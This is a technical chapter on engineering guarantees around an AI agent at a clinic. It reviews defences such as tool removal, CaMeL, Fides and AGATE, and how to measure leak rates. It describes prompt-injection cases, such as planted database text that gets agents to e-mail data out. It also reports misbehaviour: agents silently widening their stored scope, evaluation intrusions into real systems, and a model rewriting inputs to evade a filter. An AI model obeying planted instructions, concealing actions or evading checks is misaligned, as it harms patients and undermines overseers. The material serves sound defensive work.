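The clinic can change the software around its model so that a guarantee no longer depends on what the model writes or on a receptionist's attention. Each change removes one or more of the premises listed in the worst-case test. The simplest changes are the strongest, because an engineer can confirm them by reading a tool's definition. More complex changes let the agent do more work, but they depend on people getting labels and policies right.

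### Removing tools and parameters

A model cannot use a tool if the software neither offers it nor accepts calls to it. Removing the web-fetch tool, for example, prevents the model from using it to send data out in web addresses. The clinic can also keep a tool but remove a parameter, as in the hotel experiment. If an e-mail tool takes only the text from the model and gets the address from the session, the model cannot use it to write to a stranger. The model still chooses the text, so it could send the patient bad advice, or another patient's details if it had read them.

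*Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) compared removing tools with asking a model not to use them. The experiment used 507 tools and a *proxy*, a program between the agent and its tool servers. The proxy reads the agent's role from a signed token and returns only the tools for that role. It checks the role again at each call, because a model can name a tool it was never offered. Uppala wrote 200 requests designed to get agents to use another role's tools. One, sent to an analytics agent, claims to come from the chief financial officer and orders a $5,000 refund. The table shows how often each model chose a forbidden tool.

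| Model | No restriction stated | Permitted tools listed in the prompt | Forbidden tools removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

Lee and Lee cite these results but wrongly describe the first column as control by prompt alone. Nobody told the models about any restriction in that condition, so those rates measure how readily the models chose the tools, not how often they disobeyed. Uppala also required the models to choose a tool every time, which probably raised the rates in the first two columns. The zeros follow from the design and would hold for any model, but the rates in the middle column could change with the next model release.

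In a separate test, Uppala gave the models 140 ordinary requests and allowed them to decline. Removing the unpermitted tools, instead of listing the permitted ones in the prompt, raised Llama's success rate from 77.9% to 82.1% and lowered Qwen's from 60.7% to 48.6%. Haiku completed under 20% either way. Removing tools therefore did not consistently lower the success rate. The proxy never refused a permitted call, and it added about 1.5 milliseconds to a request for the list of tools. Removing tools does not protect against misuse of a permitted tool, a stolen signing key, or a second agent with broader rights that acts for the first.

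### Binding access to a signed credential

The clinic's assistant needs to read records, so it has to keep the tool that does this. The single-patient credential described earlier prevents the assistant from reading other patients' records, but the assistant can still send the one patient's records through any outgoing channel.

A signature proves who issued a credential but doesn't prove that its contents are correct. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026) finds that software that checks every action can reject all invalid proofs, but that a compromised signer can still supply false claims that pass those checks. If the clinic's login system matches a message to the wrong patient, the database will release the wrong record because the signature is valid.

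*AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to individual actions. It checks an agent's tool calls before they run, without using a language model to decide. It accepts permission only from the operator's settings or an approval event in the host, the software that runs the agent. A host approval covers one tool with exact inputs, so the agent needs a new approval if the recipient changes. By default, a host approval expires after 30 minutes or three uses.

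In one test, an attacker-controlled file in the agent's memory claimed that the user had approved all future refunds. When the operator had declared no tools in advance, AGATE refused the refund call because no genuine approval existed. If the operator had declared the refund tool generally available, this check would have let the call through. Across 12 business scenarios, the check refused 11 calls with no tools declared and 5 with all 22 declared. An operator who declares every tool to save time gives up much of the protection, but Zhang and colleagues did not measure how many ordinary tasks fail when none are declared.

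AGATE's guarantee depends on its code, the operator's settings, its stored approvals and the host's ability to intercept calls. In the tests, AGATE could block calls in DeepSeek Harness but only record them in OpenCode, although a flag showing that AGATE is installed would be true for both hosts.

### Closing outgoing channels

The clinic's list of channels has to be complete, because a record can leave through any channel the clinic forgets. *PACE* (2026), which proposes a defence at the boundary between an agent and its tools, counts the model's answer as a channel.

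The clinic can close some channels without losing their function. *SPA* (2026) describes running a tool in a temporary container with a read-only file system and no network access, which exchanges only structured requests and responses with the host. If the clinic ran translation software this way, no translation company would receive record text, whatever the model submitted. Replacing the assistant's free-text note with a fixed list of reasons would limit what it can pass to the receptionist. The clinic has to keep the reply to the patient open, and that reply can still contain anything the model has read.

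A weaker option is to leave a channel open and search each message for protected text. AGATE also does this, by recording 12-character pieces of what the agent reads and looking for them in the parts of a tool call that carry data out. In one test, AGATE refused a call because its inputs matched a recorded source. The agent rewrote the inputs, and AGATE allowed its next call, to a simulated tool for permanently deleting e-mail. Translating the text would defeat the search too.

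The search also blocks legitimate calls. AGATE refused at least one call in 6 of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios. Of the eight refusals, five came from agents properly reusing text they had read, and two from files that merely had matching names. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how many of these tasks failed as a result.

### Separating private data from untrusted text

Willison's *dual LLM pattern* (2023) limits what can influence an agent's decisions. A *privileged* model plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted text, which goes to a *quarantined* model that has no tools. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced CaMeL, which builds on this pattern.

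*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how the privileged model sees the user's request and the tool descriptions, then writes its whole plan as a Python program. An interpreter runs the program and keeps each tool's result in a variable whose contents the privileged model never sees. If the task requires a model to read that result, the program passes the variable to the quarantined model. The interpreter also tracks where each value came from and can check a policy before each tool call.

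For the patient who asks about her scan, the plan would be to read her record, fetch the advice page, have the quarantined model write the advice, and reply. Under CaMeL, an instruction on the page to e-mail the record reaches only the quarantined model, which cannot send e-mail. The page can still distort the advice, and if the plan has branches that depend on the page, the page can influence which branch runs.

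Separation alone does not pass the worst-case test, because an opponent who replaced the privileged model could write a plan that e-mails the record. With separation, though, the guarantee rests on a narrower assumption, that the privileged model plans well when it has read only trusted text. CaMeL also trusts the user's request, and the clinic's users are members of the public. If a patient asks for her neighbour's record, the privileged model may plan to fetch it, so the clinic still needs the single-patient credential.

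The protection can fail when agents work together, even if each one runs CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one agent queried a database of job applicants, another sent notifications and a third coordinated them. Someone had planted text in the database telling agents to e-mail the data to an outside address. The coordinator pasted a summary of the database's contents into its request to the notification agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The notification agent's privileged model read the planted instruction and added the e-mail to its plan. Their solution, *multi-CaMeL*, passes instructions and data between agents separately and does not allow an instruction to depend on a tool's output.

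*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, with comparable task performance. In 2026, Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo for groups of agents and found greater drawbacks. They tested each model on 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacked ones.

| Model | Ordinary tasks completed without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With multi-CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL |
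|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% | 1.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% | 36.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% | 24.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% | 2.1% |

Running CaMeL in each agent cut the attack success rate to 0.5% or less for every model, and multi-CaMeL stopped every attack. Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 ordinary tasks, perhaps because they resembled a security test. It completed 91.1% of the other 45 without CaMeL and 84.4% with either version of CaMeL.

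GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without protection, so on this benchmark CaMeL lowered its score by 13 points and stopped no additional attacks. But the attacks were fixed in advance. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this result doesn't show general immunity, since adaptive attackers in a large competition succeeded against every frontier model tested. They also ran CaMeL without any policy on where data may go, so the table shows the performance lost to planning in advance, not to keeping data secret.

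### Labelling data and blocking forbidden flows

Information-flow control adds a rule about where data may go. In Fides, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, each value can carry a label that lists its permitted readers and marks it as trusted or untrusted. When two values combine, only people on both lists may read the result, and the result is untrusted if either value was. For example, if A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a summary of both. As before, a model's output takes the combined label of everything the model has just read.

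Fides checks two basic policies. A tool call with serious consequences must come from trusted data, and data may be sent only if every recipient is on its list of readers. The table applies these rules to the patient's question about her scan. The clinic has decided to trust what a logged-in patient asks about herself. "Provider" means the company that hosts the model.

| Step | Value or action | Permitted readers | Trusted? | Decision |
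|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The patient's question | Patient, staff, provider | Yes | The planning model may read it |
| 2 | Her record | Patient, staff, provider | Yes | The planning model may read it |
| 3 | A request for a web page about her type of scan | Patient, staff, provider | Yes | Blocked, because the site's owner is not a permitted reader |
| 4 | The clinic's stored copy of that page | Anyone | No | Kept in a variable that the planning model cannot see |
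| 5 | Advice that a quarantined model writes from the record and the page | Patient, staff, provider | No | Kept in a variable |
| 6 | A reply to the patient containing the advice | Patient, staff, provider | The decision to reply is, the text is not | Allowed, because the patient is a permitted reader |
| 7 | An e-mail of her record to a stranger | Patient, staff, provider | Depends on where the address came from | Blocked, because the stranger is not a permitted reader |

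Step 3 blocks something helpful the assistant would do. The clinic can avoid this problem by downloading all the preparation pages every night, so that no request depends on a patient's record.

In step 7, an opponent in the planning model's place could type the stranger's address itself, and the address would then count as trusted. The rule about readers would still block the e-mail, because the list of readers comes from the record and the model can't change it. That rule therefore passes the worst-case test for text that the agent copies or rewrites, while the rule about trust protects only against text from outsiders.

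Step 6 allows untrusted text to reach the patient. If someone has tampered with the page, she could receive advice to stop taking a medicine. Costa and colleagues also leave replies to the user unchecked by default. This suits an employee asking about their own mailbox, but a clinic that answers the public has to turn the check on, which their design allows.

Costa and colleagues tested Fides, which hides untrusted text in variables, on AgentDojo in 2025 with GPT-4o. With the policies off, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent and 21 against Fides, but none succeeded against either with the policies on. The policies cut the basic agent's completion rate from 75% to 37% on office tasks and from 93% to 20% on messaging tasks. Under the same policies, Fides completed 59% of office tasks and 48% of messaging tasks, although it did worse than the basic agent on travel tasks (41% against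 73%).

Fides leaves open what an observer could infer from the agent's choices, such as which tools it calls. CaMeL tries to track some of these inferences. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, the paper behind RANDORI, found two leaks in how it does this:

- **Skipped lines.** Suppose a program sets a variable to "true" and changes it to "false" only if a patient's test is negative. If the test is positive, the program skips the change, and the variable keeps its public label although its value now reveals the result. An e-mail that depends on the variable then goes through.
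- **Repeated attempts.** Whether a policy blocks a run can reveal one bit about a secret. CaMeL retried failed runs in a loop that nothing tracked, so an attacker could extract a whole secret one bit at a time.

RANDORI runs on an interpreter that Garby and colleagues proved secure with the proof checker Lean. Attackers still succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs, and those two attacks must fall outside what the theorem and the chosen policies cover.

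Labelling every value is a lot of work, so some designs label whole tools. *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026) presents SAMOS, a gateway that all of an agent's tool calls pass through. Each tool has one confidentiality level, high or low, for what it reads and another for what it writes, and the gateway keeps a level for the session. In the GitHub attack described earlier, the agent first reads a public issue, which sets the session's level to low. When the agent then follows the planted instruction and tries to access a private project, the gateway blocks the call. SAMOS needs no change to the agent, but it relies on the tools behaving as labelled. Ntousakis tested it on only that attack and gives no figures for completed tasks.

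This rule would stop the clinic's assistant from opening a record after it had read a public page. Reading the record first is riskier. In Ntousakis's design, each tool call updates the session's level. If a public page could lower that level after the assistant had read a record, a later e-mail to an outsider would look harmless. A clinic that used this design would have to keep each session at the highest level it had reached until the session ended.

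### Answering from permitted data only

The calendar example showed that a message can reveal private data without containing any. *Secure multi-execution* prevents this by generating each output in a run that receives only the data its recipient may see. Algehed and Flanagan (2020), in *Transparent IFC Enforcement*, explain it with a program that handles public and secret data. Software runs the program twice. One run gets only the public input, and the software keeps only its public output. The other run gets everything, and the software keeps only its secret output. For a program p with input x and any number of levels, the result is

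ME[p](x) = ⋃ p(x↓ℓ)@ℓ, taken over every level ℓ.

Here x↓ℓ is the part of the input that level ℓ may see, and @ℓ keeps only the output meant for that level.

Suppose an employer asks when a patient will be back at work. The clinic would generate the reply in a run that receives the return date from her sick note but not her diagnosis, and has no tool for looking it up. For a given return date, the diagnosis then cannot change the probability of any reply. This prevents the leak without relying on a monitor to detect it, which no monitor limited to a single run could have done.

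The method doesn't change the output of a program that was already secure, as long as both runs finish. If the program did use the secret in its public output, the software silently replaces that output with one computed without the secret. The clinic's reply to the employer could then be vaguer, and the two runs might contradict each other, for example by giving the employer one date and the staff another.

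The method needs more computation as the number of levels grows. If each combination of n people's data is a separate level, there are 2ⁿ levels, which is 1,024 for ten people and over a million for twenty. Algehed and Flanagan prove that any method that treats the program as a black box, prevents all such leaks and leaves secure programs unchanged takes time exponential in the number of people. The clinic can avoid most of this computation, because a session that answers one employer needs only that employer's run.

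### Does strict enforcement defeat the purpose?

People deploy agents partly because agents can decide what to do next based on what they have just read, and strict enforcement restricts this. Peters-Gill and colleagues also tested CaMeL on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks. CaMeL reduced task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest. Most failures occurred because the agent had fixed its plan before seeing the data. In some, an agent that could not find data for the requested machine or dates returned data for similar ones, and the program continued with the wrong data because no model looked at the result before the next step.

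The loss depends heavily on the task. Costa and colleagues call a task *data-independent* if the same steps will complete it whatever the data contains. Only 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks do not meet this definition, compared with 44% of its banking tasks. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to follow instructions in a file, which is the risk that the CaMeL reruns exposed. The benchmark counts refusing such a task as a failure, even though the system is meant to refuse it.

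Moving an appointment takes the same steps every time, so the clinic should lose little on that task. A general office assistant would lose more, which makes the objection serious in its case. Gentler enforcement can reduce some of the loss. *APPA* (2026) gives an agent ways to recover from a forbidden action instead of ending the task. It reports no successful attacks in 1,320 protected runs, with 64% to 91% of tasks completed.

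### Labels that are wrong, missing or a matter of judgement

Software that enforces a label can't check whether the label is right. In their AgentDojo tests, Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted every data field that any of the benchmark's attacks used. No attack succeeded, which shows what enforcement achieves when the labels anticipate every attack, but a clinic has no list of the fields that attackers will use.

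The clinic's labels in the table could be wrong. The clinic trusts the record because staff write it, but if the booking program copies patients' messages into the notes, a planted instruction could enter the record under a trusted label. Labels can also be missing, for example when a diagnosis appears in a general note.

A label on a tool can be too coarse to be accurate. GitHub's file-reading tool, for example, opens both public and private files. Ntousakis suggests either having the tool report which kind it opened or splitting it into two tools, though the second option relies on the planning model to pick the correct tool. AGATE has a similar weakness with advance permissions for particular recipients. It accepts a call if any one recipient matches, so a message to an approved address could also go to an unapproved one.

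Exceptions call for judgement too. Fides can allow a yes-or-no answer drawn from an untrusted page to influence an action, on the grounds that one bit can hardly carry an instruction. The same reasoning is dangerous for secrecy, because whether a patient has HIV is also one bit. Costa and colleagues did not use this exception in their tests. Garby and colleagues object that nobody can tell an intended exception from a leak on any given run. In their own programming language, a programmer must write each exception explicitly, and they prove that an exception about trust does not weaken the guarantee about secrecy. A reviewer can then find every exception in the code and ask who approved it, although the proof can't show that the approval was wise.

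## Measuring the dependence that remains

Suppose the clinic has made these changes and also wants its assistant to write to employers. A patient recovering at home asks it to tell her employer when she can return and what work she should avoid. Her doctor has put both in a free-text note that also explains her diagnosis, so software can't easily give the model "no lifting until 14 March" without the reason. A separate field for work restrictions would solve this. Until doctors fill one in, the safety case needs the premise that the model's letters to employers reveal nothing about a diagnosis beyond what the date and the restriction reveal. The clinic can't prove this, but it can measure how often letters reveal more.

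### Setting up the test

The clinic starts with a closed copy of the assistant, with the same model, instructions and tools but only invented patients. A program stores the copy's outgoing e-mails instead of sending them. Before the first run, an engineer should try to reach an outside address from inside the copy. Someone should also read the logs during the test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* explains that the company found its models' intrusions into real systems by reviewing old transcripts, after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident.

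Each invented record contains *planted values*, such as a consultant's surname and a reference number that appear nowhere else in the system. If the reference number turns up in a stored e-mail, the assistant must have taken it from that record. Every record needs its own values so that the tester can see which record leaked. The values should also look realistic, because one like "SECRET-123" could alert the model to the test.

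A search for planted values will miss a leak that is worded differently, such as a letter that wishes the patient well after her operation. *Paired runs*, the method behind the scheduling audit described earlier, can reveal these leaks. The tester gives the assistant the same request, return date and restriction twice and changes only the diagnosis, perhaps from a knee operation to alcohol withdrawal. The model's wording varies even when the input doesn't change, so the tester also runs pairs with identical diagnoses to see how much the letters differ by chance. The tester should decide beforehand which differences count.

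One way to compare the letters is to give a reader 100 of them, half from each diagnosis, and ask the reader to guess each patient's diagnosis. Someone with nothing to go on will be right about 50 times. Sixty or more correct guesses would happen by luck only about 3% of the time, so a score that high would suggest that the letters contain some trace of the diagnosis.

The test should include ordinary requests as well as attacks, since agents also leak without being attacked. Attacks should arrive through every text the model reads, including the employer's message and any patient messages that staff have copied into the notes. The tester should report the leak rates for ordinary requests and attacks separately. If 1,000 ordinary requests produce no leaks and 50 attacks produce 5, the combined rate is only about 0.5%, even though the rate under attack is 10%.

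Evaluators should judge each trial by the stored e-mails and the log of tool calls, because the model's own account is unreliable. In the hotel experiment, none of the twelve agents that changed their stored scope mentioned it to the user.

### Counting attempts and leaks separately

A trial can end without a leak because the model didn't attempt one or because other software blocked the attempt. Suppose a tester runs 200 attacks designed to make the model send a letter to a stranger. The model tries to send it in 60 of them, and the address check blocks all 60. The leak rate is zero, which is good evidence that the check works, but the attempt rate is 30%. The blocked trials are not evidence that the model resists the attacks. If an engineer later loosened the check, the same attacks could produce about 60 leaks.

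If the model never attempts anything forbidden, the trials don't test the check. The tester can fix this by replacing the model with a short script that makes every forbidden call, which turns the worst-case test into an experiment. To measure the model's restraint, the tester can switch the check off inside the closed copy. With the check on, a model might give up after the first refusal, hiding what it would have done next.

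The provider's own filters complicate the count. The security company Reco attacked Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 and gave them nearly identical safety scores. But Fable 5 returned an empty response 61% of the time, compared with 1% for Opus 4.8, which usually explained its refusals. An empty response doesn't leak anything, but it leaves the patient without her letter. The tester should count empty responses, refusals and completed letters separately.

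The log also has to record which model answered, since it may not be the one the clinic selected. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that safeguards route some Fable 5 queries to Opus 4.8, in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The blogger paddo reports in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (2026) that in Anthropic's own tests of the next version, Fable 5.1, every successful attack ran on the fallback model. A tester who recorded these trials under "Fable" would not know which model needed attention.

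### How much a clean test proves

Let p be the true probability that a trial fails. If trials are independent, the probability that n of them all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If the true rate were above this limit, fewer than one test in twenty would show no failures. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large n the limit is close to 3/n.

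| Trials with no failures | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures the limit allows in 10,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 80 | 3.7% | 370 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

The row for 80 trials matches the scheduling audit, which found no leak. The true rate may well be zero, but a model that leaked 3% of the time would still pass an 80-trial test about 9% of the time. If the clinic expects 10,000 letters a year, finding no leak in 80 trials is still consistent with 370 of those letters disclosing something.

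Published limits differ because some researchers use a two-sided interval, which puts half of the 5% at each end. The two-sided limit is 4.5% for zero failures in 80 trials and 3.5% for zero in 105. The one-sided limit for zero in 105 is 2.8%. A reader comparing two results should check that both were calculated the same way.

Supporting a claim of at most 1 failure in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. At a minute each, they would take 500 hours on one copy of the assistant, or about 17 hours on 30 copies in parallel. Running them is feasible, but writing enough realistic and varied requests is harder.

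A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so the clinic would need about 47,000 trials to support the same claim. If the clinic instead rewrites the model's instructions to fix the leak, the count starts again from zero, because the earlier trials tested a different assistant.

This arithmetic leaves out the model's record elsewhere. A good record can lower the limit if it comes from a system with similar instructions, tools and attacks. Without one, a statistician who starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely gets a limit of 3.6% from 80 clean trials, almost the same as before.

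### Prompt-injection rates in 2026

Evidence from elsewhere usually comes from a *system card*, a document in which a developer reports its tests of a new model. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 gives separate rates for different settings, numbers of attempts and safeguards. The coding rates for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 in the table below come from Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy, which took them from Anthropic's June card. The remaining figures come from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Gray Swan, an outside security firm, produced those for the general test.

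| Model | Setting | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Constrained coding environment, no safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, attacks that adapt | 200 per scenario | 2.09% |
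| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, attacks that adapt | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser agent | 129 scenarios | 0% |

Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in one environment, but in another it gave way to most attackers who kept trying, so a rate is nearly useless to a reviewer without its setting and number of attempts. The tests may also have differed in difficulty, so the coding rows do not show that Opus 4.8 was weaker than Opus 4.6.

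Newer models clearly do better on the same test. The rate on Gray Swan's test fell by almost two-thirds from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5. The browser result is the most encouraging in the table, but zero in 129 scenarios still gives an upper limit of 2.3%, even if those scenarios were a random sample of what the agent will meet. None of these tests involved a doctor's note or a letter to an employer, so the clinic can use them to choose a model but not to estimate how often its own premise will fail.

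### Attackers who adapt

The formula assumes that future trials will resemble past ones, but an attacker who learns from failure will change the attack. *Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested this with automated jailbreaks, which try to get forbidden content out of a model, on 7,826 harmful requests. Static obfuscation, which disguises a request in a fixed way, hardly ever worked. The strongest adaptive method, which searches through many versions of an attack, succeeded against Opus 4.8 on 11.5% of the requests. A tester who used only the static attacks would have concluded that the model was almost immune.

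GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 fixed attacks in the CaMeL comparison, so the formula would give an upper limit of about 0.3% on the attack success rate, but only for attacks like those.

A tester can let people or a second model revise each attack after seeing the result. Public competitions do this on a larger scale. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe one that tested prompt injections hidden in outside content. The collaboration included Gray Swan, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and staff from the British and American government institutes that test AI. Even a competition's results apply only to the attackers who took part and the time they had.

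The clinic should therefore report the share of whole attack campaigns that succeed and state how many attempts each campaign includes. It can also limit attempts in software. If the assistant stops reading messages from an employer's address after 15 in a day, the success rate after 15 attempts matters more than the rate after 200, though an attacker with several addresses gets more tries.

### Sessions that fail together

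Trials are often less independent than they look. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on an older model had a success rate of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. Most likely, some situations are easy to attack while in others nearly every attack fails, so repeating an attack in the harder situations adds little information.

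Repeating the same scenarios can make a clean test look much stronger than it is. Suppose the clinic writes 30 scenarios and runs each 100 times without a leak. The formula gives a limit of 0.1% for 3,000 trials. But if the model always does the same thing in a given scenario, the clinic has observed only 30 cases, and the limit is 9.5%. A common correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of repeats per scenario and ρ is the correlation between them. With m = 100 and ρ = 0.5, the 3,000 trials count as about 59 independent trials, which gives a limit of roughly 5%. The clinic would learn far more from adding scenarios than from adding repeats.

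Failures in use can also cluster. If an instruction gets into a template that doctors copy into their notes, every letter based on that template carries the same attack. A clinic that sends 10,000 letters a year, with an average of one failure per 10,000, could therefore go ten years without a leak and then have ten in one week.

### Models that suspect a test

A model may behave more carefully when it recognises a test, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe". Running more trials doesn't solve this. If the model recognises the trials as tests, even 30,000 of them only measure more precisely how it behaves when tested.

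The tester can make trials harder to recognise by basing them on past requests, with names and details changed, and by including the irrelevant material found in a normal record. The tester can also run a deliberately artificial version for comparison. If the model leaks less in that version, signs of a test may be improving its behaviour, and results that show no leaks are less trustworthy. If the leak rates match, the model may still have recognised both versions as tests.

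Checking real letters avoids this problem because the model has no test to recognise. Clinic staff could read a random sample of the letters the assistant sends and compare them with the patients' records. If 300 letters contain no leak, the upper limit on the leak rate for ordinary requests is 1%. The clinic still needs the closed copy, because staff could miss a subtle disclosure and the sample would probably contain few attacks or none.

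### When a measurement goes out of date

A test result applies to the assistant the clinic tested, and the model is the part most likely to change. *Your AI coding agent can read everything you can* (Heaton, 2026) describes an October 2026 report by the security firm Adversa AI, which The Register also covered. Adversa used a web page to attack GitHub Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent. One model carried out the attack in 50% of attempts, and two others refused. When model selection was set to Auto, the outcome depended on which model the software chose.

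GitHub (2026) says that users can see which model Auto used, which contradicts Adversa's account. It also says that the models Auto chooses from will change over time, so a measurement made on Auto is an average over a mix of models that may differ next month. The clinic should select one exact version, avoid names such as "latest" that a provider can point at a new model, and test any fallback model separately.

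Even a fixed choice doesn't last long. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and Fable 5.1 on 1 September, and announced the next version on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A clinic that took each upgrade would have had to repeat its measurements every ten to twelve weeks. It would need to do so even if the developer's average scores improved, because the new model could still do worse on letters to employers.

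Changes to the *system prompt*, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, also require a new test. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 reports that safety instructions in the claude.ai app's prompt made the model handle harmful requests better than it did for developers using it without a system prompt. A developer who relied on the app's results would overestimate the safety of a system without those instructions.

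Adding a tool can open an outgoing channel. The model also reads the tool's description, which can affect its behaviour even if it never calls the tool. Rewording a description or removing a tool can change how the model uses the others. Behaviour can also change if the assistant gains a memory file, starts answering in another language or receives notes from a new source. By contrast, moving the database to a faster machine shouldn't require repeating the measurement if the model receives the same text and has the same tools.

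Each result needs a record of the model version, the system prompt, the full tool list with descriptions, the settings and the attacks used. After a change, the clinic can begin with a few hundred trials to catch an obvious regression before paying for the full test. If 300 trials produce no failures, the upper limit on the new assistant's failure rate is 1%, even if the old one passed 30,000 trials.

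## Writing the condition into a safety certificate

The clinic's engineers can now check several settings, but they can only measure the one premise about the model. The clinic's start-up program still represents all of this as four true-or-false values. A conditional safety certificate keeps that quick check but also records what each value supports, what cancels it, and what the system may still do without it.

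### How a conditional certificate works

Daniel Schneider and Mario Trapp introduced conditional safety certificates, or *ConSerts*, in *Conditional safety certificates in open systems* (2010). Schneider and colleagues explain that a ConSert belongs to one system, such as the earlier baler. Its *guarantees* are the safety properties assured for that system, such as not making the tractor accelerate by itself from a standstill. Its *demands* are the safety properties required of other systems. Runtime evidence covers other relevant facts, such as whether the tractor is working near houses.

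A Boolean function, a formula built from "and" and "or", takes the demands and runtime evidence as inputs and returns whether the guarantee holds. A system can have several guarantees for the same service, ranked from best to worst, each with its own function. The baler has three. The best allows full automation everywhere, and the next allows it only in certain areas. The last always holds, but it forbids the baler to steer the tractor or start it moving.

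When the farmer couples the machines, evaluation starts with the systems that don't depend on the others. They check their own runtime evidence and report which guarantees they can give. The systems that depend on them then check whether those guarantees meet their demands. This continues up to the baling application, which receives the best guarantee whose function is true. Safety experts or an authorised body have already examined the argument behind every function during development, but nobody did this for the clinic's four flags.

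### Two trucks and a failed sensor

Reich, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Engineering of Runtime Safety Monitors for Cyber-Physical Systems with Digital Dependability Identities*, apply the method to two trucks that drive close together to save fuel. A person drives the front truck, and software controls the speed of the rear one. The gap between them must be at least

d = v·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v + ρ·a)² / 2b − u² / 2c.

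Here v is the rear truck's speed, ρ its reaction time, a its maximum acceleration during that time and b its minimum guaranteed braking. The front truck's speed is u, and its maximum braking is c. The first three terms give the rear truck's stopping distance, and the last is the front truck's braking distance.

For each quantity, engineers can either assume the worst value and justify it from physics, or measure the quantity on the road. Assuming the worst, for example that the front truck brakes at up to 9.81 m/s², is simple but makes the gap longer than necessary most of the time. If they measure instead, the measuring equipment must be as dependable as the hazard requires.

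The trucks measure the front truck's speed, and the certificates join the evidence like this:

- Front speed correct to within 2 km/h = wheel sensors healthy AND engine-based estimate healthy
- Front speed correct to within 4 km/h = engine-based estimate healthy
- Short gap = radio delay under 300 ms AND rear speed reading healthy AND front speed correct to within 2 km/h
- Medium gap = radio delay under 300 ms AND rear speed reading healthy AND front speed correct to within 4 km/h

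If neither gap is available, the trucks may not drive as a pair.

If the wheel sensors fail, the front truck can guarantee only an error of at most 4 km/h instead of 2 km/h, so the rear truck drops back to the medium gap. At 80 km/h, the formula adds about 1.2 metres to the gap for an error of 2 km/h and about 2.5 metres for 4 km/h. The trucks use a little more fuel but continue safely.

### Where a language model does not fit

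This works because engineers can name the ways a speed reading can go wrong. Both manufacturers understand "more than 2 km/h too high" and can test for it. No such list of faults exists for a letter to an employer. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper on contracts for agents, that nobody can list an agent's possible failures at design time.

The trucks also measure speed in two ways that work on different principles, so one fault is unlikely to affect both. A second language model is less independent of the first. Bensalem and colleagues point out that the leading models share much of their training data, and that one misleading text can defeat every safety layer that runs on the same model.

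Also, no instrument shows whether a model is currently behaving well. The clinic has only the results of earlier tests, and an attacker may be choosing the model's inputs, which doesn't happen with a wheel sensor.

Assuming the worst value still works, though, because the surrounding software limits what a model's output can do, just as physics limits how hard a truck can brake. A guarantee that passes the worst-case test can therefore go into a ConSert in the usual way, with the model treated as a component with no guarantees of its own.

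### Certificates and contracts for agents

Most recent proposals for agents also certify the software around the model. *A2AS* (2025) describes certificates that list an agent's permissions, such as reading certain files and writing none, but don't cover its authority. Software then enforces the listed permissions.

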